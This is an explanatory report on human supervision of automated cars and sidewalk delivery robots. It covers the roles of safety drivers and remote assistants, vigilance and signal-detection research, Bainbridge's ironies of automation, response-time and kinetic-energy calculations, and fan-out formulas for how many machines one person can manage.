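# Human Supervision of Automated Cars and Sidewalk Delivery Robots

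## What people do for automated cars and delivery robots

Software drives automated cars and sidewalk delivery robots, which carry passengers and goods through cities. Both are now regular commercial services. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported a fleet of 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week in its February 2026 post *Advice, not control*. Serve Robotics, a meal-delivery company, reported more than 2,000 robots in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). People still support these machines. Some ride inside or walk alongside, and others work at screens, sometimes on another continent.

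Companies call these people supervisors, agents, specialists or tacticians, but it is hard to tell the job from the title. The job may be watching a machine for trouble, answering a query it sends, or driving it from a desk. A person may be good at one of these tasks and unreliable at another, so any judgment about safety has to start with what the person does.

### The machines

A typical robotaxi is a passenger car with added sensors and computers. Waymo uses the electric Jaguar I-PACE, which weighs over two tonnes. It drives at the speed of surrounding traffic, inside a service area that the company has chosen and tested. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) give the software data about the road.

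Sidewalk robots are far lighter than cars and more varied. The six-wheeled model from Starship Technologies weighs about 38 kg empty, travels at about 4 mph, and has twelve cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. It usually stays within two miles of the store, on routes the company has already mapped. The City of Boston asks operators to keep robots near 5 mph on sidewalks and under 150 pounds with cargo. Newer models can go much faster. Serve's third generation reaches 11 mph, and Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reported up to 13 mph for a robot that also uses streets and bike lanes. A two-tonne car at 30 mph has roughly 3,000 times the kinetic energy of a Starship robot at 4 mph.

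An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its standard J3016. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) explains that the grade depends on how much of the driving the system performs on a sustained basis. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a person watches the road throughout. At Level 3, the software does all the driving, but a person must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its limits, because it can bring the vehicle to safety by itself when it cannot continue. A Level 5 system can do this without those limits.

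SAE wrote J3016 for motor vehicles on roads, and sidewalk robot companies use its terms rather loosely. Starship describes its Level 4 operation as "little human interaction during each journey". For Serve, Level 4 means that its robots can run without humans in the loop for periods of time. Both companies build robots that stop by themselves, but neither description includes reaching safety without help, which is the part of the definition that matters most for supervision.

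That safe state is called the minimal risk condition, which Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) define in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* as a stable, stationary state that minimizes the risk of a crash. For example, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway.

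Stopping is not automatically safe, though. Wolf and colleagues assume for their framework that the maneuver always succeeds. Waymo has built a tool for cars that have stopped partly in the travel lane of a fast road. It lets a specially trained agent prompt the car forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is on the shoulder. Waymo told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training, but the company would have had little reason to build it if cars always stopped in a good place. A small robot is also badly placed if it stops in the middle of a crosswalk, though it is fairly harmless on a wide sidewalk.

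### People beside the machine

A safety driver sits in the driver's seat, sees the road directly, and decides when to use the ordinary steering wheel and pedals. An alert from the car may help, but the driver's job is to step in without waiting for one. Wolf and colleagues treat vehicles with safety drivers as Level 2, whatever level the software is being developed for, because a person supervises them all the time. In an early filing, Waymo distinguished a fleet with test drivers from a driverless fleet in which everyone aboard, including employees, was a passenger.

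A safety monitor is a company employee who rides in any seat of the vehicle and can stop it or call for help. A monitor in the front passenger seat sees nearly everything a safety driver would see but can do much less about it, because the monitor cannot steer around obstacles. Here too, the person starts the intervention.

Sidewalk robots have their own version of this role, the field handler, who walks with a robot, follows it or retrieves it. Serve once had "followers" trail its robots for safety, and CREtech's *Serve Robotics' new autonomous sidewalk delivery robots don't require human assist* describes the company's plan to stop using them in certain areas. A follower can see the robot and its surroundings directly and step in without being asked, while an on-call handler arrives after a problem has occurred, usually because a remote colleague has requested one. Serve sends a nearby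 team member when a robot is damaged or too low on battery to return. Robotaxi companies have similar crews, who drive stranded cars away manually.

### People at a distance

Remote monitoring means watching one or more machines for trouble. The person monitoring may see live video, or only positions, battery levels and error messages. Someone who only monitors does not steer, but can typically order a stop or pass the case to a colleague, and has to initiate either action.

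Wolf and colleagues split this work between a fleet manager, who monitors all the vehicles, and a remote operator, who handles one at a time. They do so because building situation awareness takes effort: a person has to perceive what is around a vehicle, understand it and foresee what comes next. They doubt that one person can do this for a single car while also overseeing a fleet. Shi and colleagues decline to treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because a person can watch effectively only with a defined thing to look for. That is a good argument about job design, but the separate category is still useful for questions of attention, since looking for trouble is very different work from waiting for a call.

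In remote assistance, a person gives the machine information or advice while its software keeps control. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent has live feeds from the exterior cameras, a 3D rendering of what the car has detected, and a rewind function. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the worker can also hear sound picked up by the car and see its planned actions. The agent can answer a question, mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or propose a path. The ADS usually starts the exchange, but Shi and colleagues also include proactive assistance, in which an assistant who is already watching sees that the vehicle needs help.

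Remote driving means steering, accelerating and braking from a distance in real time. The operator works from video and must keep watching for as long as the machine moves. Remote driving can begin when the machine requests help or when the operator takes over. Tesla permits it for its robotaxis only as a last resort, and operators must take over at 2 mph or less and drive no faster than 10 mph. It has been much more common on sidewalks. *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) described remotely piloted robots in Los Angeles and Chicago, although Coco has since moved toward letting the software drive.

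Shi and colleagues distinguish assisting from driving by where the human input enters the vehicle's software, not by the operator's equipment. They divide the software into sense, plan and act stages. A person is assisting if their input feeds the sensing or planning, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. In their example, a car has stopped for a dark patch on the road, perhaps a shadow. An operator uses a steering wheel to "drive" straight over the patch on the screen, but this counts as assistance because the software uses the input only to conclude that the patch is harmless.

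In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman divides the work differently, into the roles of operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. There is a separate dispute over whether an assistant is legally a driver.

### A car stops at a row of cones

Waymo gives the example of a car that sends a request at a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones. The software detects the cones but cannot determine with enough confidence which lane they close. The car may still be moving when it sends the request. A Motional car typically comes to a controlled stop first, or is already moving very slowly, and its request includes a proposed plan for the agent to approve or replace.

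Waymo's system sends the request to a free agent certified for that type of question. The agent looks at the camera feeds and the 3D scene, perhaps rewinds to see how the cones looked from farther back, and answers that the cones close the right lane. Waymo gives a median one-way latency, the delay between sending a signal and receiving it, of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. The whole exchange takes seconds, so the agent presumably spends most of that time looking and deciding. The software keeps working on the problem in the meantime, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

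When an answer arrives, the software checks it against what the sensors detect now. If a cyclist has since entered the suggested path, the car waits. If the path is clear, the car moves into the open lane, and the agent becomes available for another car's request. If the advice doesn't solve the problem, a Motional car stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it.

The companies' safety case relies heavily on this check on the advice, but the check is weak when the advice is to disregard something the software has detected, such as an object lying in a drivable lane. Shi and colleagues argue that a human must then keep watching, because the car is outside the conditions in which its own collision avoidance is reliable. Advice can also be wrong without the sensors revealing the error. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites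 a federal investigation in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

### A robot stops at a blocked crosswalk

Suppose a sidewalk robot on its way to a customer reaches a crosswalk blocked by a parked delivery van. This example is invented, but Starship and Serve have described the steps that would follow.

A Starship delivery robot has to wait at the curb for a gap in traffic, because the company tells drivers that they need not wait for a robot, even at a zebra crossing. According to Starship Technologies' *Robots and road users* (2022), the robot's sensors detect moving objects up to 90 meters away, and it sometimes starts across and then reverses when a car appears. If a van blocks its way, a gap in traffic does not help, because the robot crosses only at points that the company has mapped and cannot simply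 try farther up the street.

Whenever a Starship robot stops, for any reason, the system notifies a remote assistant, who can take control. To protect the privacy of passers-by, Starship sends the assistant only a low-resolution video feed and obscures it further. The assistant uses this feed to work out where the robot is and what is blocking it. If a van is in the way, for example, the assistant has to check whether a car is coming from behind it, choose when to move, steer off the curb and around the van, and line the robot up with the ramp on the far side, where the software can take over again.

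A Serve robot is built to override a supervisor's command and brake if the command would put the robot at risk of a collision. This should keep it from hitting the van or a pedestrian, but it doesn't protect against a car approaching from the side, because braking would leave the robot in the lane.

The person at the cones supplied one fact, while the person at the crosswalk looked for traffic, decided when to cross and steered the robot over the few meters where it is most exposed to traffic. Sidewalk robot companies have often had people handle crossings this way. MIT Technology Review's *Why sidewalk delivery robots still need safety drivers too* (2018) reported that Starship's robots could then cross a road alone only half the time. Kiwibot's robots drove from corner to corner unaided but needed a teleoperator to cross the street, according to ITS International's *Watch your step sidewalk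 robots are here*. Starship now claims over 99% autonomy, but Serve still lists intersections first among the places where its supervisors help.

### Watching all the time or waiting for a call

Under continuous monitoring, the person has to find the problem. Nearly everything on the screen is normal and nothing marks the moment that matters, so the person has to stay attentive through long stretches in which no action is needed. With event-driven support, the machine sends a request when it needs help, and nobody watches between requests. The drawback is that the person knows nothing about the scene when the request opens and has to understand it within seconds.

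The two arrangements also fail differently. A tired monitor can miss a visible error, while even an alert assistant does not hear about an error that the software fails to detect, because the software sends no request. Wolf and colleagues' framework partly addresses this by letting the fleet manager ask an operator to look at a vehicle that behaves oddly but has reported nothing. This helps only if the odd behavior shows up in the data that the fleet manager sees.

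Most robotaxi companies describe their support as event-driven. Waymo's agents do not passively monitor cars, and Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a vehicle at will. Other companies' descriptions are less clear. Zoox has written that its staff monitor the fleet, but also that they are not in the loop until a request arrives. Starship's website describes robots as "constantly monitored by a remote assistant" in one answer and assistants as "on standby" in another. Both statements could be true if monitoring means watching a map with alarms, but a person watching a map would not see that a robot was moving steadily toward an open trench.

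### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

A person in the seat or at the desk is a safeguard only if that person can notice the problem, judge it correctly and act in time, and has the authority to act. The three abilities roughly follow the sense, plan and act stages that Shi and colleagues use for both the human operator and the software. Authority depends on how the company has designed the machine and the job.

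Each role is demanding in a different way. A safety driver has full authority and a direct view, but must notice problems unprompted and may have only a second or two to act. An event-driven assistant is alerted by the machine and usually has more time because the car can wait. Waymo states that such requests are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. The assistant's main difficulty is judging the situation correctly, which the agent in the school bus case failed to do. By design, the ADS may also reject the assistant's advice, which guards against human mistakes but can prevent the assistant from correcting the software's.

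An intervention succeeds only if all four conditions are met, so moderate weaknesses add up quickly. As an illustration, if a person meets each condition in 90% of the cases that got past the one before, the intervention succeeds in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴). Good results on one condition therefore cannot stand in for results on the others. If a volunteer in a simulator brakes quickly after a warning tone, that shows people can act in time once warned, but not that they would have noticed the danger without the tone. For a safety driver, noticing the danger is usually harder than reacting in time.

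## Why people miss rare failures in machines that usually work

People had trouble noticing rare problems long before automated cars. In the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. The operators were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and his experiments began the research that now applies to safety drivers and remote monitors.

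### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a six-inch pointer on a plain white face. See's *Vigilance* (2014) reports that the pointer moved 0.3 inches every second and occasionally jumped 0.6 inches instead. Volunteers had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 double jumps per half hour, while Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives 12 in 20 minutes. At those rates, only about one movement in 100 to 150 was a double jump.

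Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later studies, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

Mackworth also tried to prevent this decline. Shalev reports that a half-hour break after the first half hour restored performance completely. Some volunteers were waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting made them worse overall, but they improved sharply after the call. Others had a second display showing an aircraft and were told to expect more signals when it entered a danger zone, but this had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute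 the improvement after the call to the interruption, since urging people to be attentive did nothing by itself. A company that employs monitors therefore has better reason to schedule breaks than to remind staff how important the job is.

### Why a good watcher learns to report nothing

A person supervising a machine can miss a failure because it does not stand out from normal operation, or because they notice something odd but decide it is probably nothing. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person can tell failures from normal operation. The criterion is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a failure.

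Suppose a remote monitor judges 10,000 short clips of delivery robots, some of which show a failure. Each clip leaves an impression of trouble, which we can treat as a number. For normal clips the number varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and for failures it varies around 3 with the same spread, so d′ is 3. The monitor reports a failure whenever the number exceeds a threshold c. If p is the share of clips that show a failure, and a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

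c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)]

With misses and false alarms equally costly (k = 1), this gives the following results.

| Failures among 10,000 clips | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,666 (93%) | 334 |
| 1,000 | 779 (78%) | 115 |
| 100 | 49 (49%) | 12 |
| 10 | 2 (21%) | 1 |

The monitor's eyesight is equally good in every row. A strict threshold becomes sensible only because failures are rarer. With 100 failures, a monitor who kept the first row's threshold would catch 93 of them but raise 661 false alarms.

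In traffic, a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the formula gives the same threshold for 100 failures as in the first row. The monitor should then accept that about seven in eight reports will be false. Few employers would be happy with so many false reports, and an employer that complains about every needless stop teaches its monitors to raise their thresholds again.

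Real watchers shift as the example predicts. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which volunteers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for rows with one slightly larger disk. The share of such rows ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people found more of them but also raised more false alarms. In a simulated baggage search, people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when fewer than 1% did.

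Part of the vigilance decrement may have the same cause. Watchers tend to overestimate at first how often signals occur, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. A reanalysis of 30 studies supported this explanation, which does not require fatigue. Signals typically make up 2% to 5% of events in laboratory studies, and Grier et al. (2003) note that the rate in real work may be lower. Serious errors by a commercial robotaxi are surely much rarer than that, so laboratory results may well understate this drop in reporting.

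Researchers disagree about whether people also lose sensitivity over time. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a substantial average loss of sensitivity, 0.71 on a standardized scale. Critics answered that most watchers raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so a stricter criterion shows up only as fewer detections, which looks like lost sensitivity. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, report that recent studies find more robust evidence for a stricter criterion and for lapses, moments when the person fails to respond at all. Klein and Feltmate still think it goes too far to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every task. The cause matters because an employer can lower a monitor's threshold by rewarding caution, but rewards will not help much if the monitor's mind has wandered.

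### Bainbridge's argument

A watcher who notices the failure still has to deal with it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes this harder too. Her argument concerns industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and with watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
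2. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than in ordinary operation.
3. It also requires a detailed sense of what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to build up. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.
4. Watching the automation doesn't solve this, because nobody can attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
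5. Companies install automation because it does the job better than the operator. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives people a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. The most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

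The argument applies unevenly to vehicles. Fading skill is probably a minor problem for a safety driver who drives home in an ordinary car every evening. It is a bigger problem for a remote driver, who gets less practice driving remotely as the software improves. The fifth step is weaker for cars than for the plants Bainbridge described, since a person may still understand an odd street scene that confuses the software. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of Bainbridge, argues that engineers treat human variability as a liability, even though few of their solutions would work without it.

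She also recommended that machines shut down automatically where doing so is simple and does little harm. That suits a robot on a wide sidewalk better than a car in a freeway lane. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system. She also warned that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until control is lost. For example, a car that keeps correcting for a worsening steering fault would look normal to its safety driver until it could no longer correct enough.

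### Out of the loop

The sense of the process in Bainbridge's third step is close to situation awareness. The standard account, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, divides situation awareness into three successive levels: perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. A driver might perceive a van stopped at the curb, understand that it is making a delivery, and foresee that someone may step out from behind it. A driver who only perceives the van has no reason to slow down.

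Drivers keep their mental picture of their surroundings up to date because every action depends on it, but someone who only supervises can let it lapse without any immediate consequence. When the automation fails, the supervisor has to rebuild that picture before acting well, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people watched clips of a three-lane road. They needed 7 to 20 seconds to reproduce the layout of the traffic, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own. People can grasp the gist of a scene in well under a second, so a supervisor may feel ready to act before understanding what the other cars are doing.

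People who trust a machine are more likely to lose track of what it is doing. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested this idea in 1993 with volunteers who performed several simulated flight tasks while automation monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring the gauges was their only task.

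Parasuraman's group called this automation complacency. The volunteers were busy, not lazy as the term suggests, and they directed their attention where it seemed most useful. A safety driver who has checked the road a thousand times and never needed to intervene has learned to expect no harm from a brief glance away. US investigators cited automation complacency in the 2018 Tempe crash, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

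Supervisors can miss a failure because they are complacent and don't look, or because they look but dismiss what they see because their criterion for deciding that something is wrong is strict. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can detect complacency but not a strict criterion.

### Too little to do, then too much

People can also fail because the job demands too little of them or too much. Underload lets attention drift during long uneventful stretches, while overload gives a fully engaged person more to perceive and decide than time allows. One supervisor can experience both within a minute. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes how routine monitoring leads to disengagement, after which a rare hazard suddenly demands a great deal of the supervisor.

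Their own experiment mostly concerns overload, the second half of that sequence. Eighteen people monitored a simulated car or drone for about ten seconds before up to three others converged on it at 15 meters per second. Participants found drones more demanding and understood those scenes less well, since a threat could also come from above or below. A vest that vibrated to show the direction of a hazard improved their self-rated awareness without adding to their workload. This result is encouraging for overload, but the experiment could not test boredom because ten seconds is far too short to produce it.

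Grier et al. argue that staying attentive to a dull display takes continuous effort, contrary to an older view that such tasks are tedious but undemanding. An underloaded monitor, with almost nothing to do, can therefore still end the shift exhausted.

Better automation makes underload worse because failures become rarer, so the person gets less practice and has more reason to trust the machine. In the worked example, when failures drop from 100 to 10 per 10,000 clips, the share that the monitor catches falls from about half to a fifth. The number of missed failures still falls, from 51 to 8, so the better machine is safer overall. But a company that assumed its staff would still catch half of all failures would overestimate the safety of its service.

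Giving each person more machines to watch can relieve boredom and saves money, but it can easily overload the person. Jing Feng, a psychologist quoted in NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers*, notes that people can monitor two vehicles very well but do much worse with four. Adding machines also raises the chance that two of them need help at once, especially if they are near each other and meet the same hazard.

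### Does the decrement exist outside the laboratory?

Few jobs resemble the laboratory task of watching a pointer on a blank clock face. In *In Search of Vigilance*, Hancock (2013) argues that the well-known decline in detection over time is better seen as a result of forcing people to monitor than as the loss of a capacity. He also argues that vigilance may be one of the psychological phenomena that modern technology has created. Companies that require people to watch screens all day are imposing this kind of monitoring, so his argument suggests redesigning the job before looking for people with better attention.

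Some experiments support the critics. Adams and colleagues had people watch complex displays with 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found that their performance declined little or not at all, according to the National Academies. The watchers still missed many signals, but at a steadier rate. Jerison, however, found that performance declined from the first signal when people watched three displays at once. In another study, people who had practiced until the task was automatic showed no decline. Street monitoring is hard to make automatic, because this kind of practice needs a consistent target and failures on a street take many forms.

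Whether a monitor notices a failure also depends on how long the signal lasts. Klein and Feltmate cite a conclusion by Donald Broadbent, an early theorist of attention, that detections don't decline over time when the signal stays in view. A sidewalk robot stuck against a curb is visible for as long as it is stuck, so even a tired monitor will probably find it eventually. A car drifting toward a cyclist gives a signal that lasts a few seconds. The decline in detection over time is therefore a more serious concern for cars, and for robots at crosswalks, than for robots that have merely stopped.

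The laboratory task may also be too easy. Mackworth's volunteers knew what a double jump looked like, whereas a remote monitor may have to recognize a kind of error that nobody has described. The decline that prompted this research appeared among radar crews at work, before anyone had built a clock test. The theory gives good reason to expect people to miss failures during long, uneventful supervision, but the 10% drop on Mackworth's clock can't be used to estimate how many a safety driver will miss.

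### The cold start

Event-driven support avoids much of this problem because the machine alerts the assistant when it needs help, so the assistant can rest between requests. However, the assistant must then make sense of a street scene without having seen what led up to it.

Mutzenich and colleagues argue that remote operation differs from the situation Endsley described. Her account treats awareness as an ongoing process, fed by the person's immediate surroundings. A remote operator who connects to a car is somewhere else and hasn't seen what happened before that moment. The operator starts without even the rough idea of the weather, the speed and the kind of road that a distracted person in the driver's seat would have.

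The video that the remote operator then sees leaves out some of what a driver in the car would perceive. A forward camera gives weaker depth cues than a direct view, and sound may be poor or absent. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, single out the road's slope and the vehicle's speed, which a driver partly feels through the body. Mutzenich and colleagues also point out that the operator can gain information, since the vehicle's sensors may detect things a driver would miss and other vehicles in the fleet can supply information about the road ahead.

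The way a machine requests help makes a large difference to how quickly its operator understands the problem. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on varied terrain, operators took about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, but 162 seconds when it could not give a cause. City streets and current displays are different enough that neither figure should carry over directly. The gap still matters because software is least able to report a cause in the situations it interprets least reliably, and those are often the ones where human help is most needed.

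Taking over without having followed the situation is much less dangerous if the machine can wait somewhere safe. Bainbridge observed that people are impressive problem solvers when they have time, but are less effective under time pressure.

An assistant can also adopt a strict criterion for rejecting plans when the software proposes one with each request, as Motional's does. If almost every plan is sound, the assistant has good statistical reason to approve the next one after a brief look. Bainbridge noticed something similar in plants that required operators to keep a log to keep them attentive. People can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

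Feng and colleagues propose a compromise they call proactive remote operation. Operators would get more information from the vehicles and monitor them more closely, so they could anticipate trouble before a request arrives. This should shorten the cold start, but it brings back some of the watching that event-driven support removes. NC State described testing the proposal as the next step. To limit the watching, a company could alert an operator a minute before a car reaches a known construction site or a robot reaches a difficult crossing, though that would only help with trouble the company can predict.

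## When a person can act in time: speed, delay and the number of machines

A minute's warning is enough for almost any intervention, but most trouble on a street gives far less. Whether a person can still help depends on how far the machine travels before anything they do takes effect. That distance is

d = v × (L + R)

where v is the machine's speed and L is the total latency (the time video takes to reach the person plus the time a command takes to travel back). R is the response time, from the moment the trouble becomes visible to the moment the person acts. For a safety driver, L is zero.

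The table below sets L to zero for everyone and uses two response times. One second is an assumption for someone already looking at the danger with a foot near the brake. Thirteen seconds is the average in Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) for people watching several simulated cars. The speeds are also assumptions, for a car on a city street, a fast robot and an ordinary robot.

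| Machine | Distance in 1 second | Distance in 13 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h | 14 m | 180 m |
| Robot at 15 km/h | 4 m | 54 m |
| Robot at 8 km/h | 2 m | 29 m |

The figures in the last column are probably too favorable to remote monitors. The Coventry participants only had to decide whether a standby driver should step in, so the driver's response time would add to the delay. The machine also needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, where b is its braking rate. Assuming braking rates of 7 m/s² for a car and 3 m/s² for a robot, this adds 14 meters for the car, 3 for the fast robot and less than 1 for the slow one.

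Suppose an obstacle comes into view 40 meters ahead. The car reaches it in 2.9 seconds, the fast robot in 9.6 and the slow robot in 18. A monitor who needs 13 seconds to respond can help only the slow robot, even though the fast robot travels at less than a third of the car's speed. A safety driver who needs one second can help all three.

However, robots rarely get 40 meters of warning. If a child steps out of a doorway two meters in front of a robot moving at 8 km/h, the robot reaches the child in 0.9 seconds. A remote operator can't react in that time, and a field handler walking behind the robot would barely have time to shout. The software has to stop the robot, just as it has to stop a car when a pedestrian steps off the curb.

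At a crosswalk, the robot's own speed hardly matters because the danger comes from the cars. A car at 50 km/h covers the 90-meter range of a Starship robot's sensors in 6.5 seconds, and the robot needs about 5.4 seconds to cross a 12-meter street at 8 km/h. A monitor who takes 13 seconds to react would be too late in either case. A remote operator can help by choosing when the robot starts to cross, or by already watching closely when it leaves the curb.

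### What delay and distraction add

Network latency matters most for remote driving, where the operator responds quickly. Half a second of total latency adds about 7 meters to the distance the car travels. This increases the distance by 4% when a slow response takes 180 meters, but by 50% when a fast one takes 14.

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, collects tests of how much delay a remote driver can tolerate. Constant delays below 170 milliseconds in one study, and below 300 in another, had little effect. On a closed track, an operator with a constant half-second delay could still follow a lane at 30 km/h, with a typical sideways error of 0.4 meters. Varying delay is harder to handle than constant delay, which people can learn to anticipate when steering. In one experiment, researchers halved driving errors by replacing a variable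 delay averaging 97 milliseconds with a constant delay of 358 milliseconds.

But at 50 km/h, a car travels another 3.6 meters in the extra 261 milliseconds. That is acceptable on an empty road but not when somebody steps out, as Goodall also points out. Lane keeping is a poor test of whether a remote driver can brake for something unexpected, because a lane is predictable.

Lapses of attention usually add more delay than the network does. In Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024), a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by 5.3 seconds on average. In that time, a vehicle travels 74 meters at 50 km/h and 12 meters at 8 km/h. Cutting network latency by a tenth of a second would save 1.4 meters at 50 km/h, about a fiftieth of the distance that such a distraction could add.

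### How much harm a late response does

When a person responds late, a slow, light machine usually does less damage because it carries less kinetic energy (½mv², where m is mass and v is speed). A car with an assumed mass of 2,200 kg carries about 212 kJ at 50 km/h. The Dilly X3-R, a South Korean delivery robot, weighs just under 100 kg and has a top speed of 15 km/h, according to The Korea Times. A 100 kg robot at that speed carries about 0.9 kJ, roughly 1/240 as much as the car. South Korea already limits speed by weight, and robots above 100 kg may go no faster than 10 km/h.

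The ratio of 240 exaggerates the difference for a pedestrian, because a car that hits someone keeps most of its energy. If a 75 kg person ends up moving at the same speed as the machine that hits them, the car gives that person about 6.8 kJ and the robot about 0.2 kJ, a ratio of about 32. This difference is still large and supports accepting slower human responses for robots than for cars.

But a machine's kinetic energy is a poor guide to injuries in which it is mainly an obstacle. A 70 kg person whose center of mass drops by one meter in a fall releases about 0.7 kJ, nearly as much as the Dilly has at full speed, so a robot can cause an injury just by being in the way. The NJ Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center describes a collision in Jersey City in October 2025 that left a cyclist with a concussion and a broken clavicle. The robots there weigh up to 55 pounds and travel at up to 5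 mph, which gives them up to about 0.06 kJ. A cyclist has about twenty times as much, assuming a speed of 20 km/h and a combined mass of 85 kg for rider and bicycle.

A robot can endanger someone even after it has braked correctly and is standing still. If it stops at the foot of a curb ramp, a person on foot can step around it, but a wheelchair user crossing the street may have to wait in the roadway until it moves or go along the street to find another ramp.

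Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) make this argument more generally in *When Stopping Fails*. Minimal risk conditions rest on the idea that less motion means less risk, which assumes that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Their examples include a delivery robot that got in the way of a fire truck. They want machines to follow gestures and spoken instructions from people on the scene, which would sometimes be quicker than asking someone who works remotely.

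The danger from a moving machine grows with the distance it covers before a person acts, while the danger from one stopped in a crosswalk or traffic lane grows with the time it stays there. Assuming 600 cars an hour use the lane, about two will reach a stopped robot during a 13-second response, but 100 will reach it if help takes ten minutes. Each driver has to notice the robot and brake or swerve. The wait for an operator therefore affects safety, and it depends largely on how many other machines the operator has to look after.

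### How many machines one person can handle

Robotics researchers estimate how many robots one person can manage with a simple formula called fan-out. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) build it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working well again.

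While one robot is running by itself, the person is free for NT. In that time they can serve NT/IT other robots. Adding the original robot gives

FO = NT/IT + 1

where FO is the largest number of identical, independent robots that one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same result from the share of a person's attention that each robot takes, IT/(NT + IT). If a robot takes one eleventh of a person's attention, the person can manage eleven.

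For example, a robot that runs for five minutes between requests and needs 30 seconds of help has a fan-out of 300/30 + 1 = 11. Under remote driving, neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out falls to 1, and a better screen or better controls cannot raise it much.

Mixed fleets need a stricter check, in which each robot must be able to wait while the person helps all the others. Suppose one robot is at a crossing and can safely wait for two minutes, while two others need 90 seconds of help each. The person needs three minutes for those two, so the combination fails the check, even if both of them could wait for an hour. A dispatcher can sometimes make such a fleet workable by serving the urgent robot first, but only if the screen shows which one is urgent.

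The basic formula assumes that a robot gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A machine waits mainly because the person is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs attention. If the robot in the example waits 30 seconds on average, fan-out drops from 11 to 6. Better controls would recover little of that loss, because the operator spends no longer working on each request than before.

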